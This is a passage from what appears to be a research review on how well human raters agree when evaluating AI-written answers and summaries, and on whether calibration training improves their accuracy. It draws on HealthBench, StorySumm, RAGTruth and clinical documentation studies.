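Woehr and Huffcutt found that frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with no such training. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies, so its smaller estimate of about 0.5 deserves more weight. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters, compared with about 79% for an effect of 0.8.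 The smaller effect is still useful, but it leaves a lot of overlap in accuracy between trained and untrained raters.

In one experiment, the effects of rater training depended on what it taught. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate people on videotape. Accuracy training made the ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every score, but did not affect leniency or accuracy.

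Raters can reduce the halo effect just by giving someone more varied scores, whether or not that person's performance varied. Similarly, raters of AI answers who are told "don't let good writing influence your accuracy score" might start marking well-written answers down for accuracy without finding any more errors.

*The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* similarly reports that, in other early research, error training had almost no effect on accuracy. It also says that changing the rating scale had not been particularly useful for improving appraisals. The finding about scales fits the mixed results for rubrics and checklists, although an appraisal form from the 1970s is very different from a task-specific checklist for one AI answer.

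Frame-of-reference training may work partly by giving raters a shared idea of good and bad performance that helps them organise what they see. *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training* (Woehr, 1994) tested this explanation on 174 people and found that those who received the training rated more accurately. But this doesn't establish which part of the training made the ratings more accurate, since a session usually combines explanations, practice and feedback.

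*Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) separated these components and used a more demanding control group than earlier studies. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice improved it further. The content of the training raised agreement between raters but did not improve accuracy further.

This is probably the most useful result for AI evaluators, because it separates gains in agreement from gains in accuracy, which before-and-after studies conflate. Explaining how to read the criteria can make raters agree more without making them more accurate, much as the LLM judges in Han and Kim's experiment came to agree more with each other but not with people. To make raters more accurate as well, the session needs practice answers with carefully checked scores, and raters need to find out which of their own scores were wrong.

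### Consistency improves more easily than severity

Essay marking is closer to rating long AI answers than staff appraisal is, because essay raters also read a text and apply written criteria. Sara Weigle's 1998 study had eight experienced and eight new raters score English-placement essays before and after training. Before training, the new raters were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. After training, the two groups were more alike and most raters were more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained.

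Weigle concluded that training is better at making each rater's scores predictable than at making different raters give identical scores. Both groups received training, so the study can't separate the effect of training from that of practice. If every rater scores a comparable set of answers, an evaluator can fairly easily correct for predictable severity, but no adjustment can fix the scores of a rater whose severity changes unpredictably from day to day.

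*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences in raters' severity after calibration. Three human raters attended a structured calibration meeting before scoring 209 recorded sessions with a rubric that described scores of 1, 3 and 5. One rater still averaged 3.74 for speech clarity while another averaged 4.85, and the gap for audio clarity was about as large. Across the eight criteria, alpha ranged from −0.15 to 0.08.

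Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to most ratings being near the top of the scale, which left little variation to agree about. That explanation is reasonable for accent handling, where the average was 4.88, but less so for audio quality during interruptions, where the average was 3.20 and alpha was still only 0.05. The researchers did not measure agreement before the meeting, so the meeting may have helped somewhat, but it did not make the raters interchangeable.

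How much this matters depends on how much of the disagreement comes from severity. Among the physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's study, severity caused so little of the disagreement that a session removing it completely would hardly change overall agreement. Severity matters more in a programme where people use broad scales and each answer has only one rater, because a harsh rater can then decide an answer's score.

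### What carries over to long AI answers

The appraisal trials give reason to expect that practice with feedback will help raters apply a known standard to long AI answers. It should help most with criteria that raters can judge from the text alone, such as tone, organisation or whether an answer addresses the user's question. An evaluator can choose clear examples of each score, explain them, and let raters compare their own scores with the reference scores.

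The gains in accuracy are less likely to carry over to factual checking. A rater watching a recording of an employee has seen the performance, but a rater reading an AI-written medical answer may not know that one of the doses is wrong. Discussing ten practice answers can teach the rater to check doses, and perhaps where to look them up, but it can't supply the medical knowledge needed to judge the next 500 answers. If none of the raters has that knowledge, the session may only make them more confident in the mistakes they share.

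In a frame-of-reference trial, raters learn a standard, and their accuracy is then measured against reference scores from experts who used a similar one. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning those experts' preferences. That is fine if an evaluator wants everyone to apply one organisation's policy, but it is less reassuring if competent experts disagree about what a good answer should contain.

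It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. The studies of AI outputs measured agreement in the second round, not weeks into the main rating. Raters could gradually forget the agreed interpretations, or develop new ones as they meet cases nobody discussed. An evaluator can check for this by mixing a few practice answers with reference scores into later batches, using different ones each time so raters don't recognise them. A drop in agreement on these would be a good reason to hold another session.

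Training raters usually costs a modest amount compared with the main rating, though not a negligible one. Badawi and colleagues spent $1,500 on onboarding and workshops and $6,528 on the main phase, or about $1,090 for each of the six reviewers. The $1,500 could have paid for a seventh reviewer instead. But the main phase produced 4,924 judgments of 4,100 items, so most items had only one reviewer, and a seventh would have done little to average out the others' errors. Spending the money on training therefore seems sensible, even though the evidence for how much it helped is weak.

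## Disagreement that remains in large rating programmes

Most calibration studies of AI outputs have had fewer than ten raters. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, 186 physicians applied written criteria to AI answers. Their ratings show how often physicians still disagree when they have been told what to look for.

### How HealthBench collected its judgments

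HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which a user asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint won't stop bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer earns ten points if its first sentence or two tell the user to call for help, and eight for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses ten if it never directs the user to emergency help.

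The data on agreement cover only 34 of the criteria, called consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. Physicians read an AI answer and recorded whether it met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all 60,896 of these judgments, which cover 29,511 cases (combinations of conversation, answer and criterion). Exactly two physicians rated 94.1% of the cases. The analysis does not use the points, so it measures agreement on single criteria, not on an answer's overall score.

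In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Across its seven themes, the share ranged from 19.2% for expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for asking the user for missing information.

### Which cases split the physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas found that which criterion is being judged accounts for 15.8% of the variance in the yes-or-no labels, because answers meet some criteria much more often than others. Differences between physicians account for 2.4%, and the remaining 81.8% is the residual mentioned earlier.

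According to the model, if every physician had been equally strict, the share of rater pairs that disagreed would have fallen only from 22.0% to about 21.1%. The 22.0% is slightly below the 22.5% above because a few cases had more than two raters, and so more chances for disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

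In a second analysis, of what predicts whether raters disagree on a case, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the method. Borgohain and Mariathas take this to mean that better rubrics alone won't do much to raise agreement.

The small share of variance attributed to the criteria understates how much they differ. Each case either splits the physicians or doesn't, and most of the variance in such a yes-or-no outcome would remain even if an analyst knew each case's exact chance of splitting. One estimate, 3.9% of the variance, corresponds to a standard deviation of about eight percentage points between criteria. A criterion one standard deviation above the average would split the physicians on about 31% of cases, and one the same distance below it on about 14%. Wording doesn't explain all of this gap, since physicians have little to disagree about when nearly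 every answer meets a criterion. But the gap is too large to treat the choice of criteria as unimportant.

Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some user prompts by the kind of uncertainty involved, and Borgohain and Mariathas matched these tags to 8,526 cases.

| Kind of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Share that split the physicians | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
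|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06) |

Real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference to physicians' agreement, possibly because physicians who know the evidence is unsettled can still agree that an answer should acknowledge this. But if the user hasn't given an age or a list of medicines, each physician may imagine a different patient.

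The tags explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement. But if physicians had disagreed on cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing only as often as on cases without uncertainty, the overall disagreement rate in this sample would have fallen by nearly a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%.

Rewriting the prompts might reduce disagreement by less than the difference between the categories, because the comparison doesn't adjust for which criteria applied to each prompt, and these may have differed. Filling in the missing details would also make the benchmark narrower. Real users often leave things out, and one HealthBench theme tests whether the model notices and asks. An evaluator could remove much of the disagreement by giving every imaginary patient a complete medical history, but would then learn less about how the model handles ordinary questions.

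### Is the rest structural?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", mainly because nothing they tested made much difference to the 81.8% residual. However, some of that residual reflects agreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the case being rated. If both physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the two answers is still counted in the residual.

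The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance in labels comes from disagreement within cases. If a yes is coded as 1 and a no as 0, two labels for the same case differ 22.0% of the time, so their average squared difference is 0.220. That is twice the variance within a case, which is therefore 0.110. The total variance is 0.181, so disagreement within cases makes up about 61% of it, or about 59% after subtracting the physicians' 2.4%. The remaining 23% or so of the total must come from differences between cases that the physicians recognised in common.

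| Source of variance in the labels | In the published model | With cases separated (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Physician's severity | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Differences between cases that raters share | In the residual | About 23% |
| Other disagreement | In the residual | About 59% |
| Residual | 81.8% | – |

More than a quarter of the residual is thus not disagreement, but the physicians were still not especially consistent. They answered yes 77% of the time, so two physicians who did so at random would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of cases. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore about 1 − 0.220/0.354, or 0.38. Some of that agreement comes from the criteria, since raters get credit for both saying yes to items that almost every answer meets. Among answers judged on the same criterion, the estimate falls to about 0.28. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians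 roughly as well as they agreed with each other, which is less impressive given how low their own agreement was.

The remaining 59% could have different causes. Two physicians may have stable but different views of, for example, what counts as an early enough referral, or one of them may have skimmed a paragraph and would have given the other verdict on a second reading. The data can't separate these causes because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time, and suggest that this kind of inconsistency might make up 20–40% of the remainder.

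More raters or a second look can fix disagreement caused by slips, but not disagreement caused by different clinical standards. If standards differ, an evaluator would have to either choose one or report that physicians disagree. Until someone has the same physicians re-rate a sample of cases, "unexplained" describes this 59% better than "structural".

The data also do not show whether the written criteria improved agreement, because no group of physicians rated the answers without them. The 15.8% measures how much the criteria differ in how often answers meet them, not the benefit of having criteria. Agreement of 0.38 might be a large improvement on what the same physicians would have reached using a rating scale alone, or no improvement.

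Raters can agree that an answer meets a criterion but disagree about whether the criterion belongs in the rubric. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese medical benchmark for which physicians wrote 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 cases. Other physicians then answered 285 of the cases, and a third, independent group graded their answers. On average, these answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria. The benchmark had excluded cases on which AI models scored above 50%, so its criteria are harder to meet than most, and busy physicians also write briefly. Still, physicians who write rubrics seem to expect much that physicians who write answers leave out, and no measure of agreement between graders would reveal this.

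### Experts comparing research reports

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another large set of ratings, made with very little structure. Sixteen human experts compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. They chose the report they preferred overall, taking into account usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question, but had no rubric written for that particular question.

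Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. Lv and colleagues attribute this difference to some topics being easier to verify than others.

HealthBench's physicians, who used written criteria, agreed more often (78.0%), but their chance-corrected agreement was slightly lower. This is the prevalence effect again. Chance produces about 50% agreement on a choice between two reports, but about 65% on HealthBench's mostly positive verdicts. If only half of the HealthBench answers had met their criteria and the physicians had still disagreed 22% of the time, their kappa would have been 0.56. Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows whether the criteria helped.

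The research reports were also unusually hard to tell apart, because Lv and colleagues first discarded those with evident factual errors, muddled citations or shallow reasoning, then kept the two best for each question. Experts given one good and one bad report would presumably have agreed much more often. The 55.0% agreement in Hwang and colleagues' study of research reports isn't directly comparable either, because those experts could rate two reports as tied.

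Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model that predicts the experts' preferences. The true limit is probably higher, because the model has to match the majority of three votes, which is more stable than a single expert's vote.

### Instruments for clinical summaries

Hospitals were rating the quality of clinical notes before language models could write them, and researchers have adapted some of those older rubrics to AI summaries. The studies that trained their raters mostly report higher agreement, which at first seems to be strong evidence for calibration.

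Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, had seven resident physicians rate AI summaries of 31 phone calls about transferring heart-attack patients. Two residents listened to each call and scored the summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, most of them from the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI). They had practised on only three pilot calls. Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, had five physicians score 20 discharge summaries written by other physicians. The raters received definitions and scoring instructions but had no calibration session.

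Other studies prepared their raters more thoroughly. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) tested the PDSQI-9, a version of the PDQI for AI summaries, with trained physicians. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, Camathias, Papp and colleagues (2026) trained three orthopaedic specialists to score 40 patient histories, half written by a surgeon and half by ChatGPT. In *The use of different artificial intelligence-powered chatbots to answer questions*, Alamoush, Atrash and colleagues (2026) had two dental specialists score 40 practice answers about implants, discuss their differences and take unresolved ones to a third specialist.

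| Study | Preparation | Agreement between the human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrenn and colleagues | Three pilot calls | 62% identical scores; mean weighted kappa 0.19 |
| Bentheim and colleagues | Written instructions only | Alpha 0.45; AC2 0.76 |
| *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* | Training | Alpha 0.575; intraclass correlation 0.867 |
| Camathias and colleagues | Training | Intraclass correlation 0.64 for overall impression |
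| Alamoush and colleagues | 40 practice answers with discussion | Kappas 0.74 to 0.85; intraclass correlation 0.876 for total reliability score |

The choice of coefficient alone can produce a gap as large as the one between about 0.2 and 0.8 in the last column, so these figures do not establish that calibration raises kappa by that much. Bentheim and colleagues report both alpha and AC2, which extends Gwet's AC1 to ordered scales, for the same scores. For language and clarity, where most discharge summaries scored well, alpha was 0.02 and AC2 was 0.88. This domain ranked lowest for agreement among the physicians by alpha and highest by AC2.

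The transfer-call scores were also bunched near the top of the scale (average 4.6 out of 5), which lowers kappa. In Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026), *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two evaluators gave AI-written notes identical scores for internal consistency 87.3% of the time, with an average score of 4.94, yet kappa was −0.05. By contrast, two physicians in *IatroBench* (2026) rated how much harm the omissions in 100 AI answers could cause, and gave identical ratings to 69% of them. Their exact agreement was only seven percentage points higher than the residents', but their weighted kappa was 0.578, three times as high.

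The residents' figure is also very imprecise. Wrenn and colleagues calculated a kappa for each pair of raters and averaged them, but no pair shared more than two calls, so each kappa is based on at most 16 pairs of scores. The kappas ranged from −0.23 to 1.

Some of the residents' disagreement was real, and a calibration session might have helped with it. One summary said that a patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function caused by liver disease. Nobody on the call had said so, but the inference was clinically reasonable because the patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state. The instructions counted anything raters couldn't verify from the call as a hallucination. Wrenn and colleagues suggest rating invented facts and valid inferences separately. But calibration might also have made some ratings worse. One resident rated all five summaries with the worst agreement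 and gave the lower average score in four. This resident wrote thorough comments about missing information and wrong timings, so bringing their scores into line with the others' might have been a mistake.

The texts also differ between studies. To validate the PDSQI-9, the researchers made some summaries worse so that the scores would cover more of the scale. This is a sensible way to test whether an instrument can detect bad summaries, but it also raises alpha. The study's intraclass correlation of 0.867 is higher still because it describes the average of several raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging about five raters with a reliability of 0.575 each would give that value.

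The dental specialists' high figures may not describe their agreement after calibration, because Alamoush and colleagues don't specify which ratings the coefficients come from. The 95% interval for their intraclass correlation runs from 0.760 to 0.935, which is about the width that 30 to 40 answers would give, whereas the main evaluation covered 396. The figures may therefore come from the practice answers. If the specialists scored those before discussing them, they already agreed well without calibration. If they scored them afterwards, discussion had already removed some of the disagreement.

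Researchers can also choose whose ratings to report. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions* gives intraclass correlations of 0.622 to 0.907 for "the two retained raters", numbered 2 and 3.

Raters with the same training can agree much more on some criteria than on others. In the study by Camathias and colleagues, the three specialists' intraclass correlation was 0.71 for whether a history put events in the right order, but 0.42 for whether it covered previous treatments. Scores for previous treatments varied more than those for any other criterion, so bunched scores can't explain the lower figure. Perhaps the specialists disagreed about how to score a history when the patient had received no earlier treatment. In the PDSQI-9 study, alpha was 0.575 overall but only 0.394 for accuracy, which is probably what a hospital cares about most.

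Teams choose whether to hold calibration sessions, and that choice can bias estimates of how well the sessions work. A team that holds them may also hire specialists and write clearer definitions, which would make calibration look more effective than it is. But a team may instead hold sessions because its raters disagreed badly in a pilot, which would make calibration look less effective than it is. With only a handful of studies, there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

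## Audits of whether raters who agree have found the errors

Agreement figures can't show whether two raters who pass the same summary have both missed an error, so someone has to check the labels another way.

Agreement is usually some evidence of accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, 18 trained human annotators judged whether a source supported each sentence of an AI answer. Individually they were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. If they had made mistakes independently and had only two labels to choose from, agreed labels would have been right 0.77²/(0.77² + 0.23²), or 92%, of the time. They had four labels, so independent mistakes would have matched even less often. The annotators therefore seem to have shared some of their mistakes.

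### The StorySumm audit

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, tested whether raters who agree closely can still miss errors. They had language models write three summaries of each of 32 little-known short stories from Reddit, 96 summaries in total.

Three freelancers marked each summary sentence as consistent, inconsistent or commentary, and explained each inconsistency. This design followed LongEval's advice to judge small units. A summary failed if at least two freelancers marked the same sentence as inconsistent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, and 63.5% of the summaries passed.

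Subbiah and colleagues tried two more protocols. In the first, three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they reached the same verdict. Before the discussion, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin. In the second, GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three new freelancers read the list before judging the whole summary.

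The researchers then combined the results. They counted a summary as unfaithful if the sentence raters or the experts had judged it so, or if the GPT-4 protocol had found an error that the researchers confirmed on review. Only 37.5% of the summaries now counted as faithful. The sentence raters had identified 35 unfaithful summaries, the experts added 19, and the GPT-4 protocol added another six.

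| Human raters | Fleiss' kappa | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Faithful summaries failed (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers, by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 0 (by definition) |
| Three experts, whole summary | 0.27 before discussion | 43 after discussion | 0 (by definition) |
| Three freelancers with GPT-4's list, whole summary | 0.23 | 50 | 15 |

The protocol with the highest kappa found the fewest errors. This doesn't show that disagreement helps, because the kappas cover different units and the experts' total of 43 includes errors that came up in discussion. The kappa of 0.85 also covers many sentences that were easy to judge, and agreement about which sentences were commentary may have raised it. All three sentence raters marked the same sentence as inconsistent in only 14 of the 35 summaries they failed.

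Some of the errors the raters missed are obvious once someone points them out. One summary says that a man prepares a meal for his date before he kills her and eats her heart, but in the story he sets only one plate, for himself. Another says that a man turns a woman down and calls her a Karen, but in the story his husband calls her that. Each sentence sounds right to someone who remembers the gist of the story.

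Other errors are more debatable. The experts failed a summary that calls a dog Tomorrow, because readers are meant to realise that the dog has mistaken a farewell for its name. A more lenient evaluator might have passed it, so the 37.5% depends partly on how strict the experts were. Some of the "missed" errors may also have been marked by only one freelancer, when a sentence needed two marks to fail.

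### Judging by sentence or as a whole

For 33 of the summaries, Subbiah and colleagues also had four freelancers judge each one as a whole without help. According to the combined labels, 25 of the 33 were unfaithful. The whole-summary raters caught 12 of these and the sentence raters caught 15.

The paper divides these errors into easy and hard. The sentence raters caught all ten easy cases while the whole-summary raters caught seven, and both groups caught five of the 15 hard ones. The sentence raters' perfect score follows from the definition, because an error counts as easy only if all three main protocols caught it, and judging by sentence was one of them. So the split doesn't show that judging by sentence helps only with obvious errors. The totals are a fairer comparison. The sentence raters caught 15 of the 25 unfaithful summaries and the whole-summary raters caught 12, a difference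 that could easily be chance, and the sentence raters still missed 40%.

### Crowd workers who passed almost everything

Subbiah and colleagues also compared pools of raters on whole-summary judgments, passing a summary if at least three of four people called it faithful. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, freelancers passed 64%, and the researchers judged 45% faithful. These percentages are consistent with the subset of 33 summaries, so the Mechanical Turk workers probably failed only one.

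Workers can produce this result without reading the summaries. If four workers each pass a random 92% of summaries, about 97% of the summaries will get a pass from at least three of them. Any two workers will give the same verdict 85% of the time, which may look like consensus, though their kappa would be near zero.

Workers who all fail every badly written summary and pass everything else could have a high kappa while missing every factual error in fluent text. Planted errors are a better test of whether raters are checking facts, and LongEval's Mechanical Turk workers did little better than chance on them.

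### Noticing an error but passing the summary

Raters might also notice an unsupported sentence and still pass the summary because the rest is fine. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for this habit in four benchmarks that give each summary or answer a single label. Under the usual strict rule, a text fails if even one sentence is unsupported.

Most of these benchmarks had no human verdicts on individual sentences, so the researchers had five LLM judges assess each sentence. They then scored each text both by the strict rule, which fails a text if any sentence is unsupported, and by the average of its sentence verdicts, and measured how closely each score correlated with the benchmark's label. If the judges are accurate enough and raters apply the strict rule, the strict score should correlate better than the average.

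The table gives the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, and the number of judges for which the average correlated better. For the last column, the researchers manually checked up to 25 texts per benchmark whose benchmark label was "faithful" but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence.

| Benchmark | Strict rule | Average | Judges favouring the average | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
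|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that human labels behave more like an average than like the strict rule, but the two benchmarks with the most consistent results are weak evidence for this. HaluEval's labels did not come from raters. Its "faithful" summaries were published with the news articles, and ChatGPT wrote the "unfaithful" ones to contain errors. The result shows that some published summaries contain unsupported statements, but it does not show how people judge them.

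More than half of the sentences sampled from AggreFact-Other were fragments or otherwise unclear. Only about 4% of the 25 sampled texts contained both supported and unsupported sentences, and only texts of this kind can show which rule a rater followed.

On the other two benchmarks, the result depends on the judge, and most of the differences are small compared with their uncertainty. A small difference doesn't rule out a lot of averaging, because in the paper's simulation the average leads by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN even when 60% of the labels follow an averaging rule.

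The method also relies on the LLM judges being accurate. Measured against the researchers' own sentence labels, the judges' error rates ranged from 10% to 29%. On AggreFact-CNN, the test is valid only if a judge's error rate is below 17.5%. All five estimates are below that limit, but their 95% intervals all extend to 22% or higher. The paper's main text incorrectly reports that the intervals stay under the limit.

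The manual check is stronger evidence that some labels are wrong, since it confirmed errors in 61 of 78 flagged sentences. That rate applies only to sentences that all five judges flagged. Such cases made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN and 40% in AggreFact-Other. Some of the confirmed errors are leftover web page text, such as an invitation to click for more football news, which raters may reasonably have ignored.

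Another test in the paper is more informative about raters because it used labels that people had given to single sentences. The researchers had a model split about 10,000 sentences from two other datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, into roughly five claims each. For every judge on both datasets, the average of the claim verdicts correlated better with the human label than the strict rule did. The researchers also reviewed 20 sentences that people had passed but in which all five judges had rejected a claim. They confirmed an error in nine. In one, the number of a council resolution was wrong. In another, sales-tax collection had risen by 40%, whereas in the source it stood at 40%.

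### Forgiving errors and overlooking them

A rater who passes a sentence with the wrong resolution number probably missed the error, rather than noticing it and deciding that the correct details outweighed it. The correlation test can't distinguish these two cases, because in its model a rater's label depends only on how many sentences are truly supported.

Suppose that summaries have four sentences, each supported with probability 0.8, and that the judge is perfect. Suppose also that a rater always applies the strict rule but overlooks each unsupported sentence half the time. The rater will pass half of the summaries with one error, a quarter of those with two and an eighth of those with three, which looks like partial credit. The rater's labels have a correlation of 0.61 with the average and 0.60 with the strict rule. If the rater overlooks 70% of unsupported sentences, the correlations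 are 0.48 and 0.44. In both cases, the test would wrongly indicate that the rater is averaging.

In several of the source datasets, it is more likely that raters overlooked errors than that they saw them and decided they were too minor to fail the summary. For some of the AggreFact-CNN summaries, raters marked individual words or phrases as wrong, and the benchmark then counted any summary with a mark as a failure. Those raters never had to decide whether one error should fail a summary.

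Claim-level judging fixes only one of these problems. If raters judge each claim and a formula combines the verdicts, they can't excuse one false claim on the grounds that the other 19 are true. They might still be lenient about a detail within a claim, but smaller claims leave less room for that. The formula applies the evaluator's strict rule, so the answer in the earlier example fails because of its one error in 20 claims.

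The formula can't correct for a false claim that the raters marked as true. StorySumm's raters judged every sentence separately, yet according to the combined labels they still missed 25 of 60 unfaithful summaries. Clearer instructions may have a similar limit. In Han and Kim's study, LLM judges came to agree more with each other but no more with people.

### Searching for missed errors

Precise, agreed labels may still be valuable when they are incomplete, because a second protocol can look for what the first one missed. Subbiah and colleagues similarly suggest sentence- or claim-level judgments when evaluators need few false alarms, and a protocol such as the one with GPT-4's list when they need to find more errors. Sentence raters also record where each error is and why it is wrong, which makes their results easier to merge with someone else's.

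This is a good argument if the second search happens. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had two human annotators label each of nearly 18,000 AI responses based on supplied documents, with a third review when their annotations differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses, and on the exact passages 78.8% of the time. Other researchers later rechecked 408 responses and increased the number of passages marked as unsupported or contradicted from 86 to 865. Stricter standards or shorter passages may explain some of this increase, but probably not all of it.

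Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, rechecked a larger set of 2,675 RAGTruth responses. A language model flagged 1,546 as mislabeled, and two of the researchers reviewed those. They report 1.68 times more cases with unsupported or contradicted content than in the original labels. The researchers also used the new labels to test their own error detector, so an independent review would be more convincing.

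Using a model to choose what to review saves work, but the review will miss errors that both the model and the original annotators overlooked. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of the responses on which the model agreed with the original labels, and found those labels more than 98% accurate. That means at most one mistake in 70, which is reassuring, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%.

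In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took more care to keep the second check independent. When a group of language models disagreed with the original label, two experts judged the example without seeing either verdict. The researchers concluded that between 6% and 21% of the labels in samples from four factual-consistency datasets were wrong. This procedure also treats a label as correct whenever the models agree with it.

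How raters receive a model's suggestions matters too. Subbiah and colleagues tried three kinds of help on the subset of 33 summaries, 25 unfaithful and eight faithful.

| Help given to human raters judging whole summaries | Unfaithful summaries caught (of 25) | Faithful summaries failed (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
| A critique by Claude | 9 | 3 |
| One possible error from GPT-4, with arguments for and against | 16 | 3 |
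| A list of possible errors from GPT-4 | 21 | 1 |

With only 33 summaries and different raters for each protocol, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, raters who read Claude's critique seem to have done no better than those without help. In one example, Claude correctly noted that a character agrees to go to rehab later than the summary says, but called this minor and judged the summary consistent overall. The list helped more, but on the full set of 96 summaries it also led raters to fail 15 faithful ones, so someone has to review the errors they report.

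Adjudicators may not be able to settle every case. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on factual errors in medical answers, reports that first-pass annotators missed both major and minor errors that adjudicators later confirmed. Adding an LLM judge's suggestions identified more candidate errors but did not replace the first pass, and the adjudicators could still disagree about whether a candidate was an error.

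Skipping the second search can also distort tests of automatic checkers. Against StorySumm's original sentence-based labels, an automatic method called FABLES had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) of 67% and the experts had 69%, which could suggest that the software was about as good as the experts. Against the combined labels, FABLES scored 65% and the experts 86%. Under the original labels, the experts were counted wrong when they reported real errors that those labels had missed. The 86% is somewhat inflated, though, because the combined labels include the experts' own verdicts.

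Incomplete labels may do less harm when evaluators only want to compare systems. By the sentence-based labels, 55% of the older models' summaries and 68% of the newer models' summaries were faithful. By the combined labels, 24% and 44% were, so the newer models still scored higher. (The two groups summarised different stories, which may explain part of the gap.) But the sentence-based figures would have badly misled a team deciding whether the summaries were safe to publish.

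Evaluators can use the overlap between two protocols to estimate how many errors both have missed, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. StorySumm's sentence raters found 35 unfaithful summaries and the experts found 43, and both found 24 of the same ones. If the two groups had found them independently, the total would be about 63 (35 × 43/24), close to the 60 in the combined labels. But both groups are likely to catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher. An evaluator could check this by asking new experts to review a random sample of the texts that no protocol flagged, with enough time to compare each claim with the source.

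## What structured protocols leave out of the evaluation

StorySumm's raters overlooked errors that their instructions told them to look for. Raters can also follow a protocol perfectly and pass a badly flawed text if none of the protocol's questions covers the flaw. A summary of a murder trial that leaves out the verdict can pass every claim-by-claim check, and all the raters will agree that it passed.

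### Narrowing

Messick (1995), a psychologist who worked on educational tests, described two ways a score can fail to measure the intended quality. It can reflect something irrelevant, as when raters reward length. It can also leave out important aspects of the quality, which he called construct underrepresentation. Narrowing moves a score toward construct underrepresentation by reducing how much of the intended quality it covers.

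The choice of unit can narrow what a score measures, as in the murder trial example, and so can the choice of criteria, as with the ibuprofen checklist that had no question about stomach bleeding. Evaluators can also delete criteria because raters disagree about them. This is probably the most tempting of the three, since deleting a disputed criterion nearly always improves the agreement figure.

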